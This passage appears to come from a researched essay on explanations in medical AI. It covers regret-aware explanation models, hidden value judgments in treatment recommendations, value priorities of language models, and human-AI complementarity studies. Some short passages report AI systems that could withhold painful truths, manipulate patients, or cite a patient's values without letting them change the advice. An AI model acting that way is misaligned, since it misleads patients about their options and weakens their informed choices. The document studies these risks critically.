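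Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with informed consent is imperfect. Informed consent depends on a relationship between a doctor and a patient, so it fits explanations of individual recommendations better than explanations of a whole system. They also argue that giving someone an explanation may have value in itself, as a way of recognising their dignity. This would give a hospital a reason to tell the patient about the AI system even if the explanation did nothing to prepare her.

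### An experiment with AI consultations

In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, Guo and Chen (2025) tested how explanations affect people's feelings about a medical consultation. They asked 249 undergraduates to imagine they had been unwell and to read an online conversation about symptoms of either heart disease or AIDS. The adviser was an AI system, a physician, or the two working together. For each disease, all three versions gave the same diagnosis and treatment options.

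Each participant read two conversations. In the first, the adviser gave a diagnosis and treatment options without explaining them. The second, longer conversation added an analysis of the symptoms, other possible diagnoses, the reasons for the diagnosis and an account of the treatments. After reading it, participants felt more optimistic (4.24 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.07) and slightly less guilty (2.99, down from 3.37). The type of adviser made no significant difference to either feeling, but when the conversation included an explanation, participants perceived more empathy from the physician than from either version of the AI.

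The experiment shows that people can respond emotionally to an explanation they believe comes from an AI system. But everyone read the explained version second, so some of the change could come from reading more or thinking about the illness for longer. The explanation also combined reasons for the diagnosis with information about treatment, so it is unclear which of these raised optimism. To find out, researchers would need to give some participants only the reasons for the diagnosis, some only the treatment information, some both and some neither.

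Optimism is also a doubtful measure of preparation. The students had no disease and faced no treatment, so their hopes could not prove right or wrong. A patient who felt more optimistic because she now understood her treatment would be better prepared for it, but if she felt that way because the text sounded competent, the treatment might shock her.

Patients may also care who does the explaining. According to *Coping strategies in anxious surgical patients*, people who were very anxious before surgery found conversation with medical staff the most helpful way of coping, and they most wanted information through personal contact with the physician. They rated every coping option except the internet as more helpful than less anxious patients did. This suggests that very anxious patients may not accept AI explanations as a replacement for talking with their doctor, though such explanations could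 still be useful.

### Choosing an explanation that causes less regret

A doctor who explains an illness may have to decide whether to mention something that the patient will blame herself for. *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) models this choice mathematically and compares the model with the choices of people playing a doctor.

In their scenarios, a patient with a fatal disease asks why she has it. The possible causes are a virus, which she could not have avoided, and excessive drinking in her youth. She knows how much she drank, but only the doctor can work out whether that was too much for her. The doctor can mention either cause, both or neither, but cannot say anything false. Some patients are at ease with their past choices, while others are insecure and often wonder whether their drinking was a terrible mistake. All of them gave up alcohol long ago and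 have only days to live, so nothing the doctor says can change what they do.

The model gives each possible explanation a score:

*score = a × understanding + b × true beliefs − c × regret*

The understanding term is how likely the illness seems to the patient after she hears the explanation, since a good explanation should make the illness less surprising. The true beliefs term is the probability she now gives to the actual facts about both causes, so it penalises false implications. If the doctor mentions only the virus, for example, the patient may wrongly conclude that her drinking played no part. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* represent how much the doctor cares about each term, and *c* can differ between confident and insecure patients. The doctor in the model is more likely to choose an explanation with a higher score.

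The printed formula for regret appears to be wrong. It defines regret as the probability that the patient would have fallen ill even if she had never drunk, and the model subtracts this from the score. A doctor who followed the formula would avoid telling patients that they would have become ill anyway, even though this might comfort them. The participants' choices fit the opposite definition, in which regret is the probability that the patient would have stayed well if she had not drunk. The following example uses that definition.

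Suppose the patient has the virus and also drank too much. As in the researchers' model, either cause alone makes 25 out of 100 people ill, and both together make 50 out of 100. Before the conversation, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she drank too much and a 10 percent chance that she has the virus.

If the doctor mentions both causes, the patient sees that her chance of falling ill was 50 percent, so the value for understanding is 0.5. She knows the whole truth, so the value for true beliefs is 1. Without the drinking, 25 people in her position would have fallen ill instead of 50, so the probability that she would have stayed well is 0.5.

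If the doctor mentions only the virus, the patient has to guess whether she drank too much. Out of 100 people with the virus, she would expect 20 to have drunk too much. Ten of those 20 would fall ill, as would 20 of the other 80, so understanding is 30 out of 100, or 0.3. Ten of the 30 who fall ill drank too much, so she gives the truth, that she did too, a probability of about 0.33. Only five of the 30 would have stayed well without drinking, so regret falls to about 0.17.

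The table shows the scores when *a* and *b* are both 1 and the weight on regret increases.

| Weight on regret (*c*) | Mention both causes | Mention only the virus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.03 |

The doctor prefers to tell the patient everything until the weight reaches 2.6, because the benefit is greater than the regret it causes, and prefers to mention only the virus above that point. At every weight, mentioning neither cause scores lower than mentioning only the virus, partly because the patient knows that she drank and would probably blame the alcohol.

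Collins and colleagues recruited 125 people online and excluded 25 who failed a quiz about the causes of the disease. The remaining 100 each chose explanations for six patients. The researchers called the 49 percent who said afterwards that they had considered the patients' temperament tactful, and the other 51 percent candid. Tactful participants mentioned both causes, a virus and drinking, in 56.6 percent of cases, compared with 84.3 percent for candid participants. When an insecure patient had the virus and had drunk heavily, tactful participants tended to mention only the virus. If the patient was confident or had drunk little, they tended to mention both causes.

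The model accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the tactful group's choices and 97 percent in the candid group's. The researchers then compared versions with and without the regret term on repeated samples of the data. Removing the term lowered the figure for the tactful group from 84 to 58 percent but did not change it for the candid group. In the fitted model, tactful participants gave regret a weight of about 15 for insecure patients and almost none for confident ones. Candid participants gave it almost no weight for any patient and cared more about avoiding false implications.

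The researchers formed the groups by asking people whether they had considered the patients' temperament, which makes the difference between the groups less surprising. The regret term also mattered less when the researchers repeated the study with 120 new participants and replaced alcohol with milk. In the tactful group, the model accounted for 76 percent of the variation with the term and 70 percent without it, and the weight on regret was no longer clearly above zero. Collins and colleagues suggest that people expect patients to feel less regret about drinking milk than about drinking alcohol.

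The experiment shows that people disagree about what a doctor should say. It did not measure whether real patients feel less regret when their doctors leave something out. The tactful strategy might fail, because a patient who notices that her doctor never mentions alcohol may conclude that it was to blame. Collins and colleagues point this out, and note that a doctor may sometimes need to say explicitly that drinking did not cause the disease.

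They also hope such models will help developers build AI systems that consider people's emotions. In medicine, a system that gave great weight to regret might leave out true but painful facts, and the patient could not easily tell. Giving a comforting but false explanation would go further, and whether that could ever be right is a separate question.

Withholding information is easiest to defend when the patient has no decisions left to make, as in the case Collins and colleagues chose. The chemotherapy patient still has to choose a dose. If her oncologist or a chatbot avoided mentioning numbness to spare her feelings, she might be calmer in the two weeks before the first infusion. But if her fingers then went permanently numb, she would have far more to regret, because she could have chosen the lower dose had she known.

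## How can an explanation show whether a recommendation fits the user's values?

A patient and her oncologist can't tell from a recommended chemotherapy dose alone how the system weighed longer survival against numb fingers. They need to know which value judgments the recommendation depends on to decide whether it fits her values.

### Where values enter a system

Choosing which outcome a system should improve is a value judgment. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, criticises the choice made in IBM's Watson for Oncology. Watson sorted cancer treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended, and ranked them by disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without the cancer coming back. Doctors could look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia, but these did not determine the order. McDougall objects that some patients with a terminal disease would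 choose comfort over more treatment. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, also criticise Watson for ranking treatments by length rather than quality of life. Even a patient who only wanted to live as long as possible might have been misled by the ranking, because a treatment can delay a cancer's return without extending life.

Designers can choose an outcome that includes quality of life, such as quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in worse health counts as less. Suppose patients live five years on average after the full dose, and numb fingers reduce the value of each year to 0.8. After four fifths of the dose they live 4.6 years, each worth 0.9. Patients live longer after the full dose, but the lower dose gives more QALYs (4.14 compared with 4.0). A system that counted QALYs would reverse the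 advice. Its advice could still be wrong for an individual, because 0.8 is an average. Someone who spends her days sewing might put a year with numb fingers at 0.6, and someone who rarely uses her hands might put it at 0.95.

Values also enter a system through the examples it learns from. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that medical experts decide which treatment counts as correct for each patient in the training data. If those experts care more about long life than comfort, the system will tend to recommend the treatments they would have chosen, even though nobody programmed that priority in.

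Designers must also decide how bad different mistakes are, and how high a risk must be before the system recommends acting on it.

### The same risk can lead to opposite advice

In the sepsis case that Durán and Jongsma describe, doctors agree about a premature baby's risk but disagree about whether to give antibiotics. Suppose a system puts the risk at 10 percent. Let *p* be the risk, and suppose that missing sepsis is *r* times as bad as treating a baby who didn't need it. Waiting has an expected harm of *p × r*, and treating has an expected harm of *1 − p*. Treatment is better when

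*p × r > 1 − p*, which is the same as *p > 1/(1 + r)*

The table compares two values of *r* for 100 babies who each have a 10 percent risk. One unit of harm is one needless course of antibiotics.

| Value of *r* | Harm if all 100 wait | Harm if all 100 receive antibiotics | Treat when the risk exceeds | Advice at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 90 | 4.8% | Treat |
| 5 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 90 | 16.7% | Wait |

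Two hospitals could use the same software to estimate risk and give parents opposite advice without either making a mistake about the baby. A designer can also choose *r* without noticing, because setting the threshold at 50 percent amounts to judging that missing sepsis is no worse than giving antibiotics needlessly, which few parents would accept.

A feature attribution of the risk score would be identical in both hospitals. It might show that a low birth weight and a fast heart rate raised the baby's risk to 10 percent. Attributing the final advice instead of the score would not solve the problem, because attributions measure the influence of the inputs about the baby, which do not include *r*.

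A more useful explanation would tell the parents the value of *r* at which the advice changes. At a risk of 10 percent, treating and waiting are equally good when *r* is 9. The doctor could say that antibiotics are the better choice for anyone who thinks missing sepsis is more than nine times as bad as treating a baby needlessly. The parents could compare this with their own view without knowing which value of *r* the hospital uses.

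The parents may disagree with the hospital's value judgment and still find that its advice suits them. If they would set *r* at 12 and the hospital sets it at 20, both favour antibiotics when the risk is 10 percent. At 6 percent, the hospital would still treat, but the parents would prefer to wait because their threshold is 7.7 percent. A general statement of the system's priorities is therefore not enough, and fit has to be checked for each recommendation.

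For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the risk estimate is accurate and that antibiotics given in time prevent all the harm from sepsis. Most parents would find it hard to put a number on *r*, but deciding whether it is above or below nine is easier.

Even a perfect risk estimate would not settle the choice of *r*. Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, hold that, other things being equal, doctors ought to align their verdicts with a system more accurate than they are. However, they set aside concerns about values in algorithms.

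### Letting the patient's values shape the ranking

McDougall proposes value-flexible AI, which ranks treatments according to the individual patient's values. She objects that systems like Watson apply one generic set of values to everyone and don't encourage doctors and patients to notice that the ranking involves values. She fears a return to paternalism, with "computer knows best" replacing "doctor knows best".

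McDougall argues that the patient's values should drive the ranking and not come in as a reaction to it, even though Watson only gave advice and doctors and patients could discuss values after seeing the list. How much the order matters in practice depends on how often people accept whatever is at the top, and she offers no data on this. Her complaint about hidden values is stronger. An oncologist who knows that a list reflects survival alone can reorder it for a patient who cares about her hands, but one who takes it for a neutral ranking of the best treatments has no reason to.

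Flexibility would be simple to add to the sepsis program, since a doctor could enter the parents' value of *r*, but Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that it can work in general. Their main example is Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live and wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in six months. Asking whether she prefers a longer or a more comfortable life would miss this, because she cares about one particular date. A questionnaire that covered every such wish would be too long to use, and a short one would overlook people with unusual priorities. Answers can also go out of date. A patient who didn't want six more months of suffering might change her mind on learning that her daughter is pregnant.

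A conversation can reveal things that a form would miss. Zohny and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write dialogues between a doctor and a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer, using four styles of communication from medical ethics. In the paternalistic dialogue, the doctor recommended removing the breast. In another, the doctor first asked what mattered most in her life. The woman talked about her children and her job as a legal aide, and they agreed on a plan to avoid chemotherapy if possible. In a third, the doctor discussed her priorities with her and suggested removing only the tumour, followed by radiation and hormone therapy.

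GPT-4 wrote both the patient's and the doctor's lines, so the dialogues don't show that it can draw out the values of real patients. The recommended operation also differed between dialogues, although the woman had the same tumour each time. If patients could choose a style, as proposed, a patient who asked for a more directive one might change her treatment as well as the tone of the conversation. Zohny and colleagues warn that language models might also manipulate patients or reinforce their biases.

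### The argument for Justifiable AI

Muralidharan and colleagues think patients need something other than flexible or transparent systems. In their main case, an opaque system that maximises QALYs recommends palliative care for Alice. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy, but he follows the system because it does better on average than doctors alone. Their argument against this has five steps:

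1. Which treatment is best for a patient depends on her priorities.
2. The patient should be able to understand why a treatment fits those priorities.
3. Knowing what an opaque system optimises does not give her this understanding.
4. Knowing how the system reached its recommendation usually doesn't either.
5. Patients therefore need an account of which values would justify the recommendation.

Whether a treatment suits a patient depends partly on what the patient values. Six more months of life with severe side effects might benefit someone who is waiting for a grandchild to be born, but not someone who has settled his affairs and isn't waiting for anything in particular.

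Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who has known his patient for thirty years, tells her to trust him, and correctly picks the treatment that suits her. She has good grounds for believing him, but they still find his behaviour authoritarian because he has taken over a decision that belongs to her. Their objection is convincing if she wanted a say, but some patients prefer clear guidance from an expert, as Zohny and colleagues note. A patient who asks her doctor to choose is exercising her authority over the decision, so a justification should be available to her, but she should not have to work through it.

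Palliative care might suit Alice even though she wants to live until the birth and the system that recommends it maximises QALYs. The system might have predicted pain so severe that Alice herself would refuse chemotherapy, or that chemotherapy wouldn't keep her alive for six months. Bob can't find this out by comparing her goal with the system's, so if he follows or rejects the advice on that basis, he is guessing on her behalf.

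For the fourth step, they use the case of Hal, whose system recommended palliative care partly because he plays badminton. Many kinds of bad reasoning can lead to a good decision, so an accurate explanation of that reasoning can make good advice look wrong. Hal might reject palliative care after learning about the badminton, even though it suits him because he loves food and chemotherapy would cause nausea and mouth sores and take away his appetite.

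Some systems contain an explicit value judgment, and disclosing it helps, so Muralidharan and colleagues go too far when they claim that transparent systems would mostly fail to provide relevant information. Parents who learn that the sepsis program recommends antibiotics at any risk above 4.8 percent can see that it treats a missed case as about 20 times as bad as a needless treatment. The example also supports part of their argument, because the parents would still need the baby's risk and their own view of *r* to know whether the advice fits.

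They propose a hypothetical design called Justifiable AI. An opaque system makes the recommendation, and a second system, probably a large language model, writes one or more justifications for it. Each justification must state which values would make the recommendation right. The doctor checks the medical claims and the patient checks the values. For Alice, the second system might write that chemotherapy would add only six months of life and would moderately reduce its quality. Bob confirms that this is medically plausible. Alice replies that six months is exactly what she wants, and they choose chemotherapy. The justification has the same role as telling the parents that the advice changes when *r* is 9.

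The example also exposes a weakness in Muralidharan and colleagues' claim that the second system need not reflect how the first one reached its recommendation. They also allow that the first system might have recommended palliative care because it predicted that chemotherapy would fail. If the second system doesn't have this prediction and writes that chemotherapy would give Alice six extra months, she will reject the advice for a reason that doesn't apply to her. She could then suffer through chemotherapy and still miss the birth. Bob might not catch the mistake, because six months is plausible for patients like her. A justification can leave out the first system's calculations, but it has to use the same predictions about the patient as the recommendation.

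Muralidharan and colleagues also consider the worry that patients will feel alienated from advice that a machine reached for bad reasons. They reply that some people have opposed slavery for bad reasons, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to support it. Similarly, they argue that if Hal has good reasons to choose palliative care, he should choose it however the system reached its recommendation. They add that keeping irrelevant and distracting information from him would not be paternalistic.

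Hal can ignore the badminton if he and his doctor can confirm every claim in the justification themselves, though the system has then contributed little more than a suggestion. But if they have to rely on the system for a claim, such as how much longer chemotherapy would let him live, its use of badminton is a reason to doubt that claim too.

*Justifiability and AI*, which shares an author with this proposal, is sceptical about automating justifications because, it argues, the facts in a training set cannot determine which ethical principle people should adopt. Justifiable AI avoids part of this difficulty, because its statements are conditional and the patient supplies the values. But the software would still choose which considerations to mention. If every justification it wrote for the full dose of chemotherapy discussed survival and nausea but not numb fingers, a patient who sews might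 never think to raise the subject.

### Can an AI system have reasons?

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it is a mistake to describe an explanation as the system's reasons for its advice.

The argument concerns motivating reasons, the considerations that lead someone to act. *Justifiability and AI* contrasts them with normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on them. In its example, John thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the blood service will test it. His wish for a test explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting other people at risk.

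Graff considers two kinds of view about how motivating reasons explain a person's decision, and argues that neither works for opaque models. According to the first, a person's reasons are among the states that cause her decision or dispose her to make it. But a person who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of what she does, and it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to such an attitude. According to the second, the explanation has to show why the decision seemed good from the decision-maker's own perspective. That requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which opaque models don't have. Graff warns that talk of a system's reasons may create false expectations and possibly over-reliance.

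John Zerilli, one of the philosophers Graff criticises, holds that an explanation in terms of goals and beliefs is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it matches how the system behaves. "The system prefers longer survival to feeling in the fingers" could be useful shorthand if it correctly predicts which doses the system recommends. But it would mislead the patient if she took it to mean that the system had considered her sewing and decided that it mattered less.

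Graff's objection does not apply to values that designers put into a system on purpose. If a hospital team set *r* at 20 because its members had seen what untreated sepsis does to premature babies, they have the concerns and beliefs that Graff finds missing in the model. An explanation of the threshold would be about the team's decision. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh asks for this kind of explanation. According to Acharya (2024), in *Approaches for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh's framework includes questions about why people designed a model as they did and which values shaped it.

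The team's private motives may not matter. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that the law concerns an institution's justifying reasons rather than its staff's personal motives. A hospital could similarly defend its threshold after the people who chose it had left.

But systems also contain values that nobody deliberately chose. A team may have left the threshold at 50 percent because that was the software's default. The priorities in a set of training examples may come from thousands of separate decisions by doctors who never discussed them. In such cases nobody can give a reason for the priority, but people can still find out what it is and whether a patient shares it.

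Justifiable AI also withstands the objection, because it offers normative reasons for a recommendation without claiming that they led the system to make it. *Artificial intelligence explainability* notes that ordinary explanation methods do not offer normative reasons. The wording of a justification matters, because a patient can assess the claim "This dose would suit someone who puts survival first", whereas "I recommend this dose because I care about your survival" encourages the false expectations that Graff describes.

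### What values do language models express?

Hidden priorities are a more pressing problem with large language models, because nobody sets a single number such as *r* for these models. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred the priorities of twelve models from their choices. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas with the help of a language model, and two physicians reviewed each one. Every case offered two reasonable options that favoured different values. One case was about whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, which would protect the patient but override their wishes.

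The study used four values that are standard in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). For each value, an option scored +1 if it promoted the value, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. The researchers then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

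*log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄*

Each *d* is option 1's score on one of the values minus option 2's score, and each *w* is the weight that best accounts for the choices. A model that keeps choosing what the patient wants, even when the other option does better on the remaining values, gets a high weight for autonomy. The researchers converted the four weights into percentages that add up to 100.

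Each model answered every case ten times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered every case once. Autonomy had a share of 43.7 percent for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1 to 12.8 percent for four of the models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro). These four were further from the group than 95 percent of individual physicians were. The other eight models were within the physicians' range.

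The written answers gave little sign of such differences. On average, the models mentioned 86 percent of the values at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. Yet in 82 percent of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option had the support of more than 70 percent of them. A patient who reads a balanced discussion of her options might think the advice could have gone either way, even though the model would almost always give the same answer.

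Consistency is not a fault in itself, and the study can't show whether an individual doctor would have been less consistent than a model, because each physician answered only once. Chandak and colleagues are more concerned about scale. A patient whose doctor has unusual priorities can ask for a second opinion, but a single widely used model would slant its advice the same way for everyone who consulted it.

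The exact shares are uncertain. Eight other physicians scored the options again, and any two of them agreed only 59 percent of the time on average. With the new scores, the value with the largest share stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, though the ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The physicians were volunteers, mostly recruited through academic medical centres, and the results apply only to the model versions tested. Physicians are also an imperfect standard, because a model could match them exactly and still give advice that doesn't suit a particular patient.

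*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested more directly whether models respond to what patients say they want. Four models gave advice on two cases, one from cancer care and one from cardiology. In each case, the patient either stated no preference or made one of twelve statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated the aggressiveness of their recommended treatment from 1 to 5. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

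All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time she stated any. But their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13 to 27 percent of the maximum four-point change. Basu gives 3 to 7 percent, apparently from dividing by four twice. When the patient's statement implied more or less aggressive treatment, Gemini 3 Pro's rating moved in that direction in 62.5 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in all of them.

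Basu's study shows that a sentence such as "given how much you value your independence" is poor evidence that the patient's values affected the recommendation. Basu treats acknowledging values without changing the advice as a form of misalignment, but some treatments are right for people with very different values. Someone with chest pain may need the same tests whether or not she puts quality of life first. The study is also a small pilot, and the models rated their own advice.

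Asking a model to say more about values may not help. Basu tested six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions on the cardiology case. When the model had to list the patient's values before reasoning, its advice became slightly less responsive to them. The advice moved in the right direction somewhat more often when the model had to score each treatment against her values or disclose its own default priorities, but none of these differences was statistically significant. *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, from the Consortium on Law and Values, reports that other researchers have proposed putting such defaults on a label.

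### Would users notice a mismatch?

Neither study tested whether patients or doctors notice when a recommendation reflects priorities they don't share. An experiment could first ask people how they weigh two harms, such as a missed disease and a needless treatment, then give them advice from a system with a known value of *r*. Some would see only the advice, while others would also see attribution scores, a paragraph of reasons, or a statement of where the advice changes. The experiment would measure how often people accepted advice that fitted their earlier answers and rejected advice that did not. Asking whether they felt the system had considered their values would not be enough, since the models' responses in Basu's study always acknowledged those values.

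A patient who uses a chatbot can run a rough check by changing what she says about herself. The woman who sews could describe her case once as it is and once as if she wouldn't mind numb fingers. Chandak and colleagues did something similar with three models. When they reversed the sentences that expressed values in a case, the models changed their recommendation 23 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the researchers reran the case unchanged.

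If the chatbot recommends the full dose both times, it may have ignored her sewing, or the full dose may be the better choice for both women. To find out which, she could ask how much the full dose is likely to extend her life and how much it raises her risk of lasting numbness. Her oncologist can check the figures, and she can decide whether the extra time is worth the risk to her hands.

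## Do explanations improve the joint performance of people and AI?

Suppose the oncologist chooses doses for 100 patients a year with the AI system's help. The hospital wants to know how many of those doses will be right, and whether explanations would raise the number. It could also let either the oncologist or the system choose alone, so it has to compare their joint results with what each would achieve alone.

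### Complementarity

Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together perform better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, express it as

*L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}*

Each *L* is a loss, which measures how wrong a set of decisions or predictions was. In this example, the loss could be the share of wrong doses. If the oncologist alone gets 30 percent wrong and the system alone gets 20 percent wrong, the pair achieves complementarity only if it gets less than 20 percent wrong. A pair that gets 22 percent wrong does better than the oncologist alone, but more patients would have received the right dose if she had always followed the system's recommendations.

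A study of people using AI therefore can't show complementarity if its only comparison is with people working alone. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, discuss a group of studies in which explanations improved people's decisions but the AI alone did much better than the people. They point out that the explanations may simply have convinced people to trust the AI blindly.

### Moving people towards right and wrong advice

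These invented figures show what an explanation has to do. Each of 100 patients needs one of two possible doses. The system recommends the right dose for 80 patients and the wrong one for 20.

| How the dose is chosen | Right when the system is right (80 patients) | Right when the system is wrong (20 patients) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| System alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
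| Both, no explanation | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Both, persuasive explanation | 76 | 3 | 79 |
| Both, selective explanation | 76 | 9 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation makes the oncologist more willing to follow any advice. She accepts six more right recommendations but also five more wrong ones, so she decides correctly for only one more patient overall. Her over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) rises from 12 patients to 17. The selective explanation also leads her to accept six more right recommendations, but it helps her reject one more wrong one.

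An explanation improves the doctor's results only if it moves her towards right advice in more cases than it moves her towards wrong advice. If the system is usually right, even an explanation that encourages blind trust can improve her results. But blind trust can't take her above 80, because she would then be exactly as accurate as the system. To do better, she has to keep her own answer in some of the 12 cases where she was right and the system was wrong.

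The same persuasive explanation would do harm if the system were less accurate. It persuaded her in 7.5 percent of the cases where the system was right and 25 percent of those where it was wrong. If the system were right for only 50 patients, she would gain about four right doses and lose about twelve.

### Averages across experiments

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of reviews and solved logic problems with an AI system's help. The pairs did better than either the people or the AI alone, a result known as complementarity, which the study helped to make a standard goal. But as Fok and Weld point out, the pairs also achieved this when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

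In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Most of the systems were not generative AI. Ferrario and colleagues add that the pairs did worse than the better of the two on prediction tasks, but not on creative tasks such as producing images or text. They also report that explanations did not reliably help pairs outperform both the person and the AI alone.

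The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find papers, decide which qualify and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | Number of results | Difference in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
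|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure means that the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. The second means that using only the better of the two, person or AI, would on average have worked better than combining them. Fewer than a tenth of the results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. Removing outlying experiments shrank the second difference to −0.20 but did not reverse it.

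Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but they report no similar link between explanations and complementarity. We would expect this pattern if explanations often make people follow AI advice more readily, because most people gain from following a system that is better than they are. But the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. The researchers also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these results as exploratory.

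Dividing the work between people and AI, for instance by giving them different subtasks, was linked to better results on both comparisons, though this too is only an association.

The automation adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent from a different family of models checked another 30. The second agent agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 percent of those about full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked. The samples are small, and different models can make the same mistakes.

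### Earlier signs of over-reliance

Two earlier experiments outside medicine are consistent with Buijsman's worry that doctors may follow bad recommendations and ignore good ones. In a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Explanations alone improved their accuracy slightly, but seeing the AI's verdict improved it much more. Fok and Weld list this among the studies in which people given AI advice with explanations did not achieve complementarity.

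In the other experiment, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, professional recruiters assessed job applications. Those advised by a better AI system were less accurate than those advised by a worse one. They also put in less effort and more often accepted the AI's choice automatically. A hospital that replaces its dosing system with a more accurate one therefore can't assume that its doctors' decisions will improve by the same amount.

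### Skin diseases

Two medical experiments published in 2026 tested explanations written by large language models, and their results seem to conflict on the value of those explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. The figures below are from this preprint; *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in August 2026.

In the first part, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin marks and decided whether each mark was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Everyone saw the prediction and confidence of an AI classifier, which was right about ten of the 12. Some people saw nothing more, while others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model.

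With AI advice, average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each group.

| What people saw with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

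The written explanation helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised performance by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the written explanation would do more good than harm only if the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. The overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant, but wrong advice did significantly more damage with the written explanation than with the bare prediction.

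No group achieved complementarity. The AI was right about 83.3 percent of the images, so people would have done better by copying its answers.

In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task: they viewed 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The study was designed so that the AI was right in about 79 percent of cases. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. AI advice raised this by about 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice did almost no harm, whichever type of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes.

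That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, wrong advice could hardly lower the physicians' accuracy, because they were right about only one case in nine to begin with. Second, they may have resisted right advice too. Even with advice, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, far less often than the AI's. About 60 percent had the right answer somewhere among their three diagnoses, which suggests that many listed the AI's answer below their own.

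In a comparison group, 320 medical students relied on the AI more on the same task, which gives some support to the idea that experience protects people. But Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI completely but could not diagnose the difficult cases would also meet this definition. The finding that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw any advice is therefore partly a result of the definition.

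The written explanation raised physicians' accuracy by 8.1 points less than the prediction alone did. Zewe reports in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without any explanation, but the difference in the preprint could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). The written explanation did make physicians' confidence match more closely how often they were right, which could help them decide when to ask a specialist.

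### Radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 real patients, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses.

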